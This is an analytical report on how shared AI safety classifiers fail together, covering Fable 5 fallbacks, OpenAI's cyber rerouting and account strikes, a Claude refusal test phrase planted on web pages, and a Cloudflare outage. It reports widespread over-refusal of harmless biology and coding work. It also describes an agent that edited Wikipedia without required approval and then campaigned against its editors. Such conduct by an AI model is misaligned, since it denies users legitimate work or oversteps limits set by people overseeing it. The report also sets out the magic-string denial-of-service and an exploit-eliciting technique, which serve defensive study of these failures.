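A widely repeated complaint that Fable 5 had refused to answer "hello" goes back to a bug report that Mike Famulare, a Claude Code user, filed in the program's public GitHub repository. The Register's article *It blocked us at 'hello' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts* quotes him as writing that the classifier switched him to Opus 4.8 on the first turn of essentially every session on his account. In one of those sessions, he had typed only "hello!", and the agent had not read any files or used any tools.

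The greeting was probably not the cause. Claude Code also sends the model standing instructions and the names of any connected tools, and the software vendor Hyrax (2026) reads Famulare's report as evidence that words in this added text can trigger the classifier. That would explain why nearly every session on one account fell back even though more than 95% of all sessions did not.

If Hyrax is right, the report matters more for shared stops than it would if the classifier were flagging greetings. An agent sends its standing instructions with every request, so a trigger word in them affects all of its work. Companies that build agents from the same template would share the trigger word, as the Virginia data centres shared their reference designs.

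Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* describes how its writer asked Fable 5 "What is protein?" and was downgraded to the weaker model. By the time the article appeared, the same question got a normal response. The most likely explanation is that Anthropic had adjusted the classifier. Because deployments share the classifier, a correction reaches all of them, just as a mistake does, without customers having to install anything.

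### Broader in July

Fable 5 returned on July 1 after a suspension caused by a government export-control order, not by a classifier. It now had a new cybersecurity classifier. Amazon researchers had found a way to make the model identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the new classifier blocked this technique in more than 99% of cases but also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

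The announcement also explained why Anthropic accepts false trips. It sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, which it calls a safety margin, and it made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch. A wide margin reduces the number of harmful requests that the classifiers miss. It also limits the damage when someone tricks a classifier, because a trick that gets only slightly past the boundary reaches requests that are probably harmless.

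Anthropic's own tests give reason to doubt the July change, because several weaker models, including Opus 4.8, could find the same vulnerabilities that Fable 5 had found for the Amazon researchers. Blocking the technique therefore took away little that an attacker could not get elsewhere, while people using Fable 5 for ordinary programming got more false trips from the day it came back. Anthropic agreed that the technique had exposed no capability unique to the model, but defended the change as a way to keep the margin intact, so that a later, more serious trick would have further to go before it could enable harm.

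The notices to users became more explicit about false flags. In June, according to a user's post in OffSeq's *Fable 5 is unusable at this point*, the notice said that flags sometimes happen in safe, normal conversations. The July notice, as NDTV Profit quotes it, called the safeguards "intentionally broad right now" and said they might flag safe, routine work in coding, cybersecurity or biology.

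This did little to calm people. NDTV Profit collected screenshots in which Fable 5 had flagged questions about how a caterpillar becomes a butterfly, mitochondria and open problems in cancer research. One user wrote that Anthropic wanted people "afraid instead of empowered". In the mitochondria case, the user did get a basic answer along with the notice. Screenshots can't show how common the fallbacks were, since people rarely post exchanges that go well. *Disappointment Follows the Relaunch of Claude Fable 5* describes Reddit users who found that the filters also blocked many software development tasks.

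### Narrower in August

On August 7 Anthropic announced a new version of the biology classifier. In Anthropic's tests, the update reduced biology fallbacks across its products by about 85%. Users asking about lab results, symptoms or schoolwork could expect far fewer interruptions. Virology, toxicology and molecule design stayed blocked, and Anthropic acknowledged that professional biologists still could not use the model for their research. Flagged biology requests now went to a newer model, Claude Opus 5.

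Anthropic first rewrote the rules from which the classifier learns what to block and allow, adding detailed exemptions for harmless uses, and asked experts inside and outside the company to comment. It then produced new training examples from the rules, retrained the classifier and checked that it still generally triggered on harmful and dual-use research. Unlike raising the threshold, retraining can make a classifier better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, and Anthropic reports that this retraining did.

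According to Anthropic's help page, the new classifier took effect on August 6 in Anthropic's own apps and on its own platform, with Amazon, Google and Microsoft's services to follow. In the meantime, a question about blood test results could pass in Claude's app but still trigger a fallback in a product built on Amazon Bedrock. A faulty update released in the same order would not have affected the cloud customers at first, although Anthropic does not describe the order as a precaution.

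Anthropic gave several reasons for launching with such a broad block. Harmful and beneficial biology can look alike. Producing a live vaccine means growing the pathogen, and scientists developed the blood-pressure drug captopril from toxic components of snake venom. People with bad intentions can therefore present dangerous work as ordinary research. Waiting for a better classifier would have delayed the model for everyone by weeks or months. Anthropic considered the possible harm from misuse catastrophic, whereas after a false trip the user usually gets a somewhat weaker answer.

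The last reason is the one users dispute, because the harm from a false trip depends on the work. A student asking about mitochondria loses almost nothing, but a biologist who pays for the strongest model and never gets it loses the whole benefit, as does every other biologist on the service. In Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026), Joseph Perla, the founder of a company that routes requests between models, says that his users wanted to rely less on Claude partly because of these interventions. If enough customers switch to other models, false trips will reduce the number of deployments that share one classifier.

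Anthropic loosened the cybersecurity safeguards with the model's successor, Fable 5.1, on September 1. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports 60% fewer false positives but attributes part of the reduction to a policy change, since the new model is allowed to look for software vulnerabilities as long as it does not develop ways to exploit them. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) still found frequent refusals, with 23 of 267 tasks on the command-line test needing a fallback.

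### Fallback as a middle step

Fallback is a graded trigger because it adds a level between answering and refusing. For a single question, it preserves most of the value of an answer. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, by thezvi, reports that Mythos 5 scored 84% to 93% on ProgramBench and Opus 4.8 scored 79% to 88%. Handing every task to Opus 4.8 therefore lowered the score by about five percentage points, while refusing every task would have reduced it to zero. The gap was similar on Agents' Last Exam, where the pass rate was 22.8% on tasks that Fable 5 completed itself and 17.6% on those that its safeguards diverted. These were different tasks, though, and the diverted ones may have been harder.

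One flagged message usually moves the rest of the conversation to the weaker model. The API works similarly, sending later requests in the same conversation straight to the fallback model for about an hour after a fallback. This saves the customer from paying for attempts that would probably fail again, but it also means that an agent that reads one alarming paragraph does its next fifty harmless steps on Opus.

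An agent in the middle of a task can lose work as well. If the API is streaming the answer when the classifier acts, the fallback model continues from the text written so far, but it does not receive the first model's reasoning or the tool calls from that answer. Without streaming, the fallback model starts that answer from scratch. If the agent has already used one of Anthropic's own tools within the request, such as web search, the API returns a refusal even when the developer has set up a fallback. When an agent hands parts of a job to other agents, the developer has to set up a fallback for each agent, because the setting does not carry over.

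In September tests of Fable 5.1, LatchBio, which runs biology benchmarks, recorded 10,552 runs, and the model refused all of the long tasks. Outside the biosecurity tests, most refusals came after the model had started its analysis, typically after four commands. In 40% of these cases, the agent had opened an .h5ad file. The company suspects that the contents of the data triggered the block, in which case a developer who tested only the instructions would not have anticipated it.

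LatchBio also found that refusal rates vary with the software around the model. On the same tasks from one benchmark, Fable 5.1 refused 49.3% of the time in an agent program called Pi and 16.8% of the time in Claude Code. Two companies can therefore give their agents the same job, rely on the same classifier and get different results, because their software surrounds the job with different text. This makes simultaneous trips less likely than the shared classifier alone would suggest.

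Without a fallback, an API customer goes straight from normal operation to a refusal. The agent receives an empty or incomplete reply, which Anthropic advises developers to discard. Sending the same request to the same model again usually brings another refusal, so an agent programmed to retry until it succeeds could repeat the request indefinitely. AWS's *Claude Fable 5.1* warns customers that the newer model refuses materially more often than earlier Claude models and tells them to treat refusals as a primary response path, which means designing for them from the start.

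Even a correctly configured fallback has limited capacity. If the fallback model is overloaded, or the customer has reached its usage limit there, the API returns the original refusal. Suppose a company sends 1,000 requests a minute to Fable 5 and, relying on the published average, arranges for Opus 4.8 to take 50 a minute. If one document caused the classifiers to block 400 of those requests, 350 would get no answer. Anthropic tells developers to plan for the number of refusals they expect, but the average is a poor estimate of that number when many agents read the same document. Customers also share the machines that run Opus 4.8, so a document that reached enough companies at once could overload the model for all of them, including those that had set high limits.

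## OpenAI's cyber classifier and GPT-5.3-Codex, February 2026

Four months before Fable 5 came out, OpenAI was moving some users of Codex, its programming agent, to a weaker model, and most versions of Codex did not notify them. These users had chosen GPT-5.3-Codex, which OpenAI released on February 5, 2026. Goldman (2026), in *OpenAI's new model leaps ahead in coding capabilities*, described it as a solid advance over rival systems at programming.

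It was also the first model that OpenAI treated as "High" in cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for dangerous capabilities. A High model removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale cyberattacks, for instance by carrying out a complete attack on a reasonably well-defended target. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) says the company had no definitive evidence that the model could do this. But GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass the thresholds on all three of OpenAI's tests, so OpenAI applied the safeguards as a precaution.

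### Flags on requests, strikes against accounts

The safeguards had to distinguish attackers from security professionals who do similar work. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of asking a model to find vulnerabilities in one's code, which could be a first step toward fixing the program or breaking into it. OpenAI therefore sorted security work into categories. Low-risk dual-use work is legitimate or educational but could be misused. High-risk dual-use work includes complex exploitation techniques and large-scale scanning that do no actual damage. Harmful actions include stealing passwords or data from other people's systems.

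OpenAI trained the model to help fully with low-risk work, hold back the riskier details in high-risk work and refuse harmful actions. A monitor also checked prompts, tool calls and outputs in two steps. A fast classifier identified text about cybersecurity, and a second model then reasoned about that text and assigned it to a category.

OpenAI used the results to reroute some high-risk traffic to a less capable model, which OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* identifies as GPT-5.2. It also used them to count strikes against accounts and look for signs of serious attackers. A wrong classification could therefore change the answer to one request and count against the customer later.

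OpenAI tested the second model on deliberately hard cases, such as borderline requests and attacks that an earlier version had missed. It caught 77.8% of the prompts it should have flagged, but only 37.1% of its flags were correct. For responses, it caught 88.8%, and 24.1% of its flags were correct. Like other benchmark results for guard models, these rates don't carry over directly to everyday use. OpenAI had chosen to catch as much as possible and warned that the safeguards would sometimes block low-risk work.

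The monitor can also correctly flag high-risk requests from someone who means no harm. A person whose job is to test a bank's defences, for example, sends such requests all day. OpenAI expected this and called account-level enforcement "relatively coarse-grained". Depending on the case, it could warn the customer, restrict access to the strongest cyber capabilities, or suspend or ban the account. Experts reviewed some high-risk cases by hand.

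OpenAI looked at accounts as well as individual requests because a safeguard that judges each request separately can miss the pattern of an attack. It argues that the most serious cyberattacks are sustained campaigns whose danger shows more in the whole operation than in any one step.

### What users saw on February 12

On the afternoon of February 12, a Codex subscriber noticed that the agent had become much slower and felt different. In *Ask HN* (2026), a thread on the programmers' forum Hacker News, this user describes turning on the program's logs and finding that GPT-5.2 had written the reply. The thread also includes a complaint that the rerouting returned even though the writer had verified their identity with OpenAI.

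The user had to search the logs because Codex showed no notice. According to OpenAI, only the latest alpha (early test) version of the command-line program displayed a message when a request was rerouted, and the other versions would follow within days. Slow responses were not a reliable sign of rerouting, since they could have other causes. In *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, one user found the new model about three times slower than its predecessor and hoped this was only a launch-day problem.

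GPT-5.2 could still write code, so people's work continued at a somewhat lower quality. Anyone who blamed the drop on the new model or their own instructions had no reason to report a safety classifier, so the complaints probably understate how many accounts OpenAI had rerouted.

Users also supplied the explanation, which is second-hand. In usefulposter's Hacker News thread, a commenter called connorshinn wrote that a bug had led OpenAI to flag some users wrongly for cyber abuse, that it appeared to be fixed, and that most people did not need to do anything. OpenAI acknowledges in its documentation that it may flag legitimate activity, including activity unrelated to cybersecurity, but does not describe this bug or say how many users it affected. The bug could have been in the classifier, in a threshold or in the way OpenAI added up strikes.

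If the commenter is right, this was a simultaneous false trip. One error at OpenAI would have moved unrelated customers to a weaker model at about the same time, whatever they were working on. The consequences were mild, though, and the user reports can't establish how closely the trips coincided.

OpenAI told affected users they could regain the model by joining Trusted Access for Cyber, a programme that gives verified users more freedom in security work, but this standard remedy did not fit a fault of this kind. In *Cannot use GPT-5.3-Codex on Codex Cloud*, a user complains that joining meant submitting government ID and a selfie video. A subscriber who had found GPT-5.2 in the logs couldn't tell whether to verify their identity or wait for OpenAI to correct a mistake. The lack of information also encouraged rumours. One post on OpenAI's forum claimed that new users could not get GPT-5.3-Codex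 without verifying their identity, which contradicts the system card, where every logged-in user has access by default.

### One template, fifty developers

Most of the people complaining in February had individual subscriptions. Companies that use OpenAI's models through the API can lose access for all their users at once. According to *Cybersecurity checks*, in OpenAI's current API documentation, OpenAI may temporarily revoke a customer's access when suspicious traffic passes certain thresholds. Requests then return an error with the code "cyber_policy". How many people lose access depends largely on the safety identifier, a code that the customer can attach to each request to show which end user it came from. OpenAI may cut off the entire organisation if requests lack identifiers, but if they include them, it may cut off only the user concerned, after human review and warnings.

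Suppose a company has built an internal coding assistant on the API, and 50 developers each send it 40 requests in an eight-hour day. A quarter of the requests include the company's standard project template, which contains a harmless script that checks the company's own servers for open ports. The classifier misclassifies the script as high-risk scanning every time, so it flags 500 of the 2,000 daily requests. OpenAI does not publish its thresholds, so assume that access ends after 50 flags within a week.

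If OpenAI counts by organisation, the company reaches the limit after 48 minutes. All 50 developers then lose access to the model, even for the 1,500 requests a day that don't contain the template. If OpenAI counts by user, each developer collects ten flags a day and reaches the limit on the fifth day. The identifiers delay the cutoff, but all 50 developers still lose access at about the same time because they all use the template. If OpenAI only judges each request separately, the 500 requests with the template fail every day and the other 1,500 go through.

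Counting flags is meant to distinguish an isolated mistake from a pattern, which works if the mistakes are independent. Suppose the classifier wrongly flags one harmless text in 1,000. The chance that it flags five unrelated harmless texts in a row is one in 10<sup>15</sup>, so five flags would be overwhelming evidence that at least some of the texts were harmful. But if five harmless requests share a template and the classifier's result depends on that template, the chance that all five are flagged is still about one in 1,000. The account's record would then show five strikes for one repeated mistake.

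The steps from request to user to organisation all rely on flags from the same monitor, although they look like graded triggers. The data centres in Virginia had a similar weakness, since their counters kept them off the grid after three dips from one faulty line. If the template were public and many companies had copied it, each would reach its limit at a different time, the busiest first. A constant error in the classifier would then look like a series of unrelated suspensions over several days.

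A human reviewer could break this chain, since they would soon notice the same script in every flagged request. But reviewers have limited time. OpenAI lists the monitor's low precision as a remaining risk because false flags add to reviewers' work and can delay the discovery of real attackers. If an error affected thousands of customers in one afternoon, they would also all be waiting for the same reviewers.

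### From account checks to request checks

OpenAI recognised that Trusted Access would not suit everyone, and planned from early on to narrow the safeguards by moving from account-level to request-level checks "in most cases". It did not give a date.

By June 2026, with the GPT-5.6 models, OpenAI treated flagged requests more mildly. Codex delayed the answer while it ran a further automated check, then either released or withheld it. Users could retry with a faster but less capable model, and OpenAI promised that Codex would not switch models silently through this option, which corrected the main fault of February.

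In June, a large number of recent flags on an account could still lead OpenAI to run the extra check on every request from it, including requests unrelated to security or biology. OpenAI also planned to apply this across products, so that work in Codex could slow down the same person's conversations in ChatGPT. This covered more activity than the February rerouting, but a request that passed the check still got its answer from the model the user had chosen. By the end of July, OpenAI had shortened the help page, now called *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests*, and removed the passage about accounts. OpenAI may have ended the practice or only stopped describing it.

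By early June, OpenAI had removed both models in the February case from Codex for ChatGPT subscribers, although they remained available through the API, according to *GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.3-Codex have been sunset in Codex with ChatGPT subscriptions*.

In the API, OpenAI has so far added request-level checks to the wider measures rather than replacing them. The documentation from November 2026 covers GPT-5.6 Cyber, which OpenAI classifies as High, and GPT-6 Cyber, which it classifies as Critical, the level above. OpenAI applies request-level checks to organisations with zero data retention, whose requests it does not keep, presumably because it can't examine that traffic later. Such an organisation can still lose access as a whole if it passes the thresholds. OpenAI may limit any customer's access while it reviews the activity, so the restriction can come before anyone has looked at the case.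 The limit lasts seven days unless the customer persuades OpenAI's support staff to lift it earlier.

Under its general safety checks for GPT-5, which currently cover risky biology and chemistry, OpenAI warns organisations before cutting off their access. An organisation that repeatedly passes a high threshold first gets errors and a warning email, and loses access only if the requests continue for a set period, usually seven days. Under that rule, the company with the faulty template would have a week to find it instead of 48 minutes. The same rules are harsher on individuals. If OpenAI is highly confident that a user has violated its policies, it blocks that user's identifier, and it says that it cannot currently unblock one. A mistaken block on one person could therefore last longer than the seven-day suspension of a whole company under the cybersecurity rules.

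### Trusted Access and its own failure

Trusted Access for Cyber began as a pilot the day GPT-5.3-Codex came out. Individuals could verify their identity on a website, and companies could request access for a whole team. The programme is now called Daybreak and has two levels, Blue and Red, and Red requires separate approval. Individual members need a paid plan, a verified identity and a physical security key, which existing members had to have by October 1, 2026. Companies apply through a separate process.

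Approval reduces blocks, but OpenAI warns approved customers that they may still get refusals, "cyber_policy" errors or answers from a fallback model. Blue members get fewer refusals on GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, but on Astra, another GPT-6 model, they have the same safeguards as everyone else.

Exempting verified customers from some blocks means that a false flag reaches fewer deployments, but it also makes those customers depend on OpenAI's verification system, which has also failed. In the November version of its troubleshooting guide, OpenAI reports that it corrected a technical issue in the verification process and removed access from the affected individual Blue accounts. It apologised and asked the users to apply again, without guaranteeing that access would be restored. The guide does not give the number of people affected. They lost their exemption because of a verification error,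 whether or not the classifier had ever flagged their work.

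## A test phrase that made every Claude deployment refuse

The safeguards on Fable 5 and GPT-5.3-Codex classified text by its meaning and sometimes made mistakes. Until the spring of 2026, Anthropic's Claude models also refused one fixed string of characters with no dangerous meaning. Anthropic had put this phrase in its documentation so developers could test their software. Early in 2026, other people began putting it on public web pages, where it could stop any Claude deployment that read it.

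### Why Anthropic published the phrase

Anthropic's API can stream an answer, sending it piece by piece while the model is still writing. Starting with the Claude 4 models, a safety classifier could cut the answer off partway and mark it as a refusal. Anthropic told developers that the API would add no explanation, so their own software had to provide one. Otherwise a user might see half a sentence and then nothing. Existing products needed new code to handle these refusals. The code editor Zed (2025), for example, added it in a version released on May 23, 2025.

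Such code is awkward to test because a developer would have to write a request that breaks Anthropic's rules, and the classifier might let it through. The phrase produced a refusal on demand. According to Frichette, in *[Deprecated] Claude Magic String Denial of Service*, developers could use it to check that their software handled a partial answer and a missing explanation, and cleaned up the conversation afterwards.

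Antivirus software has a similar tool, the EICAR test file. It contains a short, harmless text that antivirus programs treat as a virus by convention, so people can check a scanner without handling real malware. EICAR works with products from many companies, whereas only Claude responded to Anthropic's phrase. An antivirus program typically isolates the test file and leaves the computer running, but Anthropic's phrase stopped the whole conversation.

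### The phrase on public pages

By late January 2026, the blogger Aphyr had added the phrase to every page of a personal site to try to reduce AI-generated spam. When Aphyr asked the Claude app about one of the pages, the app paused the chat and displayed a notice that Sonnet 4.5's safety filters had flagged the chat. Claude often read a stored copy of a page, and many users shared the same copy, so Aphyr expected the change to take a few days to work everywhere. Shared copies could also make stops coincide, because many users would start receiving the new text at about the same time.

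The phrase also affected people who were trying to learn about it. In the same month, the security researcher morattisec reported that Claude apparently stopped when given a link to Anthropic's documentation page and asked what it was. The same could therefore have happened to a developer who asked Claude for help with handling refusals.

One commenter on Aphyr's blog predicted that Anthropic would notice and remove the phrase from its documentation within about two days, but the phrase still worked in March.

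### An agent stopped by a Wikipedia talk page

TomWikiAssist was a Claude-based agent that edited Wikipedia without the approval the site requires for bots. The Wikipedian's *TomWikiAssist* reports that volunteers flagged one of the agent's articles as AI-generated on March 6, 2026. An editor then posted the test phrase on the account's talk page, where editors leave each other messages, and the agent fell silent. Gizmodo also reported that an editor had used a "Claude killswitch".

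The most detailed account is *The Refusal String Attack*, published on a blog in the name of the agent, TomWikiAssist. According to this account, a program started the agent on a schedule, and each session ended as soon as the agent fetched the talk page. There was no error message, so the failure looked like a timeout, a usage limit or a bug. The only clue was a series of usage-policy violations in the logs, which suggested that the agent was doing something wrong, so the first attempted fix was to remove its Wikipedia task. The sessions kept ending, and it took twelve hours to find the phrase.

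The operator then changed the program to replace the phrase before the model could read it, and cleared the text left over from earlier sessions. The phrase appeared on the talk page again a few days later, but TomWikiAssist (2026) reports in *The Interrogation* that these postings had no effect on the agent's responses. According to The Wikipedian, an editor who searched the public record of code changes found evidence that the operator had altered the program between the two attempts.

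An AI-written blog is a weak source for details such as the twelve hours. The sequence of events is better supported, because The Wikipedian independently reports that the agent stopped the first time and continued the second. The two accounts differ on which agent program was used, with OpenClaw named in The Wikipedian and NanoClaw in the blog.

Wikipedia restricted the agent in stages. An administrator blocked the account from editing articles but let it keep posting on its talk page. The account lost that permission too after the agent used the page to complain about the editors' conduct. The agent could still work elsewhere, and it went on to publish blog posts about the dispute. The test phrase, by contrast, kept ending sessions after the agent no longer had a Wikipedia task. It also could not target a single agent, so it would probably have stopped a journalist's conversation with Claude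 if the journalist had asked for a summary of the talk page.

### Why the stop persisted

A language model does not retain earlier requests, so software normally resends the whole conversation with each new message. If the eighth message contained the phrase, the ninth would also be refused, even if it only said "thank you", because the eighth was sent with it. Anthropic warned developers that refusals would continue until they removed or rewrote the refused turn. Resending the same history, a sensible response to a dropped connection, could not help.

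Removing the Wikipedia task did not get the agent working again because the phrase was already in the text that the program carried over from one session to the next. An agent that runs every hour and reads the affected page once a day would lose one run a day if each run started with an empty history. If the history carried over, the agent would lose every run after the first reading until someone cleared the history.

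Ordinary classifier stops can persist in the same way. In April 2026, PiunikaWeb (2026) reported that Claude Code had begun blocking security researchers from vulnerability work it had allowed a few days earlier. Once something in a conversation had triggered the block, even a simple follow-up could fail, and the researchers had to start new sessions. One of them tried to resume several sessions and got the same error each time. Several people reported the problem at about the same time. This could mean that the shared classifier had changed, but the first complaint may also have prompted others to report the problem.

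When an agent runs on a schedule, nobody is watching to notice an unfinished answer. As with Fable 5, monitoring that counts only errors misses a refusal. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* describes two other places where a refusal can look like success. When a customer submits many requests together as a batch, the API lists a refused one as "succeeded". In Managed Agents, Anthropic's service for running agents on its own systems, the session goes idle after a refusal and the main stop reason can be "end_turn", the value for an answer that finished normally. A scheduler that only checks whether the agent has finished would record a completed job. The refusal appears in a separate field, which the developer has to know to check.

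### Withdrawal by May 2026

Frichette reports that Anthropic had patched the behaviour as of May 2026, so the phrase no longer causes a refusal. The phrase was also missing from Anthropic's documentation by May 13, although the advice to reset a conversation after a refusal remained. The exact date of the withdrawal is unclear. Anthropic's release notes for developers, *Claude Platform*, have no entry about it dated between November 2025 and June 2, 2026, and Anthropic does not appear to have explained how it disabled the phrase.

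According to Frichette, the phrase affected Claude models generally, as well as Claude Code, before the patch. It also affected the Claude app in Aphyr's test, and TomWikiAssist, an agent that an outside developer had built on Claude. Anthropic's documentation associated the refusal signal with Claude 4 and later models, so older models may not have responded to the phrase. They would have been a poor fallback anyway, since Anthropic retired four of them between January and April 2026.

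After the patch, stored conversations that contained the phrase should have started working again. But developers lost a convenient test, and Anthropic's current documentation doesn't include a replacement. A company that has never seen its software receive a refusal is more likely to discover a fault in how the software handles one when a real document triggers the classifier.

People can also trigger false positives in classifiers that have no built-in test phrase. In October 2024, Qingzhao Zhang, Ziyang Xiong and Z. Morley Mao showed that an attacker could make Llama Guard 3, a guard model from Meta, block more than 97% of users' requests. Research in 2026 has examined the same problem in guards that supervise agents.

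### What a change of provider can rescue

Differences in thresholds and surrounding text can keep deployments on a shared classifier from stopping together, but they hardly mattered with the test phrase. If one Claude deployment stopped on a page, nearly every other Claude deployment that read the same text would have stopped too. However, Aphyr found that some copies of the phrase had no effect and operators could filter it out. The phrase meant nothing to other companies' models, and Frichette points out that it could reveal which products ran on Claude, because only those would stop.

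The phrase is therefore close to an extreme case, since it stops almost all of one provider's models and none of anyone else's. Suppose 400 of the thousand purchasing agents run on Claude and the data sheet for the gas detector tube contains the phrase. All 400 stop and the other 600 continue. If the 400 companies retry on another Claude model, they will probably be stopped again. If 100 of them have a backup from a different provider, those 100 recover and 300 remain stopped.

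The second provider can take over for all 100 companies only because the phrase that triggered the stop was Anthropic's own. If the sheet's ordinary wording had caused the stop, the second provider's filter might have blocked it too. The phrase gives no evidence of how often separately built filters agree on such texts, which would have to be measured by experiment.

A company that buys Claude through Amazon and keeps Claude on Google Cloud as its backup still depends on one developer's models and safeguards. Anthropic lists its refusal signal as available for all Claude models on its own API and on services from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, though it's unclear whether the test phrase worked on all of these services.

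Switching to another Claude model can help when a classifier mistakenly blocks a harmless request. In May 2026, Anthropic's *Streaming refusals* advised customers who often got refusals from Sonnet 4.5 or Opus 4.1 to try Haiku 4.5, which had different usage restrictions. This works when a classifier covers one model and not another, but it would have done little against a phrase that Claude models in general refused.

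A backup from another company also has to start at the right moment. If TomWikiAssist's operator had set one to take over whenever Claude returned an error, it would have stayed idle for the whole twelve hours. Even after a successful switch, the phrase would have remained in the conversation history. The second provider's model could have handled that history, but the agent would have stopped again as soon as the operator moved it back to Claude.

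## Cloudflare's bot detector, 18 November 2025

A backup model from another company is of little use during a network outage if both companies' services rely on the same network. Cloudflare runs such a network, with servers in hundreds of cities that receive requests on behalf of websites and apps, answer some from stored copies, filter out attacks and pass on the rest. On November 18, 2025, a faulty update to a classifier on this network cut off many unrelated sites for about three hours. *Cloudflare Outage Analysis* (2025), by the internet monitoring company ThousandEyes, lists OpenAI, Anthropic and the social network X among the companies affected.

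The classifier estimates whether a request comes from a person or a program, not whether its content is dangerous. But website owners share it much as AI operators share a moderation service.

### A score for every request

In *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025*, published the same day, Cloudflare's chief executive explains that a machine-learning model gives each request a bot score and that site owners write rules based on it (Prince, 2025). A low score means the request is probably automated. A shop might block low-scoring requests to keep out programs that copy its prices, while a news site might ignore the score. A site can also show suspicious visitors a test before letting them in.

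The model bases its score on features, which are individual traits of a request. Cloudflare lists the features in a file, rebuilds the file every five minutes and sends it to every server in the network. Prince calls this speed critical because attackers change their tactics quickly.

### A permission change and an oversized file

At 11:05 UTC, Cloudflare's engineers changed the permissions in the database that supplies the feature file. They wanted queries to run under individual user accounts instead of one shared account, so that a single bad query could not affect other users.

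The database spreads each table over many machines. Users normally query a combined table, and the pieces are stored in a second, underlying database. A query for a table's columns had returned only those of the combined table, but after the change it also returned those of the underlying pieces. The query used to build the feature file selected columns by table name without specifying a database, so it now returned the same features more than once.

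The software that read the file reserved a fixed amount of memory in advance to run faster, which limited it to 200 features. About 60 were in use. Prince writes that the file doubled in size and contained more than 200 features, but doubling 60 gives only 120, so the number of features must have more than doubled. ThousandEyes describes growth from about 60 to more than 200. When the file exceeded the limit, the program had no code to handle the error, so it crashed instead of rejecting the file, and visitors saw error pages.

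The failures then came and went. Cloudflare was updating the database machines gradually, and a query produced a bad file only if it ran on an updated machine. With a quarter of the machines updated, about three files in four would have been good. Each good file brought the network back, and the next bad one took it down. Once all the machines had the new permissions, every file was bad and the network stayed down. Hicks's *The Nov. 18 Cloudflare Outage* instead attributes the fluctuation to servers loading the file at different times. Both may have contributed, but Cloudflare's explanation is safer to rely on because the company could see which files it had produced.

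The engineers had rolled out the database change gradually, which is normally a good precaution, but the file built from the database went to the whole network at once. The gradual rollout therefore did not contain the fault, and it made the fault harder to recognise.

Internal errors don't usually disappear and return every few minutes, so the team suspected an attack. Cloudflare had recently seen a series of very large attacks that flood a network with traffic. By coincidence, its public status page, which runs on another company's systems, also failed. Some engineers took this as a sign that someone was targeting both the network and the status page.

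The first errors reached customers at 11:28, according to Prince's timeline, and an automated test detected them at 11:31. The team first focused on a storage service that many other Cloudflare products use. At 13:05 the team routed that service and Cloudflare's login product around the fault, which reduced the damage. By 13:37, more than two hours after the first errors, the engineers were confident that the feature file was responsible. Replacing it took less than an hour. They stopped producing new files at 14:24 and had an old, working file in place everywhere by 14:30, when most traffic returned to normal. The remaining services recovered by 17:06.

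### Errors from the new proxy, zeros from the old

Each request to Cloudflare passes through a proxy, a program that applies the customer's settings before forwarding the request. In November 2025, Cloudflare was moving its customers from an old proxy, FL, to a new one, FL2. Both received the oversized file but failed in different ways.

FL2 crashed and returned an error for any traffic that depended on the bot detector. FL kept running but gave every request an invalid bot score of zero, which marked every visitor as a bot on Cloudflare's scale.

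The failure would have affected online shops differently depending on their setup. A shop on FL2 that used the bot detector would have shown its visitors an error page. A shop on FL that blocked requests scoring below 30 would have turned away all its visitors as bots, because they all scored zero. Another shop on FL with no rule about bots would have received the same wrong scores from the same software, but its customers would have noticed nothing.

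A more lenient threshold would not have protected the second shop, because a rule that blocks scores below 30 and a rule that blocks scores below 5 both block a score of zero. Lowering the threshold helps only with middling scores, like that of the Brazilian time-clock message.

A crash is also easier to notice than a wrong score. Prince's graph of the outage counts server errors, and the old proxy didn't produce any, so the graph leaves out the real visitors whom sites blocked as bots. Cloudflare doesn't say how many there were.

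The second shop could have solved its problem by switching off its rule, but many customers could not log in to the control panel. The login page relied on Turnstile, Cloudflare's test for telling people from bots, which had also failed. Customers who were already logged in could still make changes. After the main repair, a backlog of login attempts overloaded the panel from 14:40 to 15:30.

The new proxy failed closed, but the old one is harder to classify because a score of zero blocked visitors to some sites and not others. On OpenAI's moderation scale, where zero means harmless, the same mistake would have let everything through. Cloudflare also sells a score for prompt injection, which is text that tries to make a language model follow an attacker's instructions. According to Cloudflare's product brief, that score runs from 1 to 99, and a lower number means an attack is more likely.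 If a fault set all those scores to 1, AI applications that block low scores would block every user.

### A safeguard that judged nothing

On November 18, requests had trouble reaching OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. The models themselves did not fail, as far as anyone has reported, and no classifier found their content dangerous. ThousandEyes recorded timeouts and server errors, which suggests that the crash caused the trouble rather than the false scores, although it does not break the errors down by company.

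A safeguard still caused the stop, since the bot detector exists to protect websites. Failures were concentrated among services that used it, and Cloudflare customers without it were more likely to stay online. A site failed if it depended on the detector when the bad file arrived, regardless of what its requests contained.

Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025), a plan published on December 19, describes two narrower responses that the company's software should have had. The program reading the file should have fallen back on validated defaults. At worst, the bot detector would then have lost its most recent adjustments. If the detector failed anyway, the proxy should have let traffic through with a passable classification. Both levels were missing, so the network went straight from a bad list of features to refusing visitors. This level-skipping happened inside one company's software and affected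 thousands of other companies.

It isn't clear how many AI products lost both their main provider and their backup that day. OpenAI and Anthropic each offer several ways to access their models, and ThousandEyes names the companies but not the products it tested.

Some customers bypassed Cloudflare by changing their domain records, the entries that tell browsers which server to contact. ThousandEyes saw the first changes around 11:48, about twenty minutes after the first errors and around the time Cloudflare publicly acknowledged the problem. X changed its records around 13:40 and became reachable again while Cloudflare was still looking for a fix. Connections to X got slower, especially far from its own data centres. The delay rose from 1.2 to 112 milliseconds in Tokyo and from 4.1 to 8.3 milliseconds in Seattle.

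Operators who bypassed Cloudflare's network also gave up its bot filtering and other protections. They were in effect choosing to fail open manually, which some evidently considered better than staying offline. Some returned within hours of the repair, and others waited a day or longer.

### The outage of December 5

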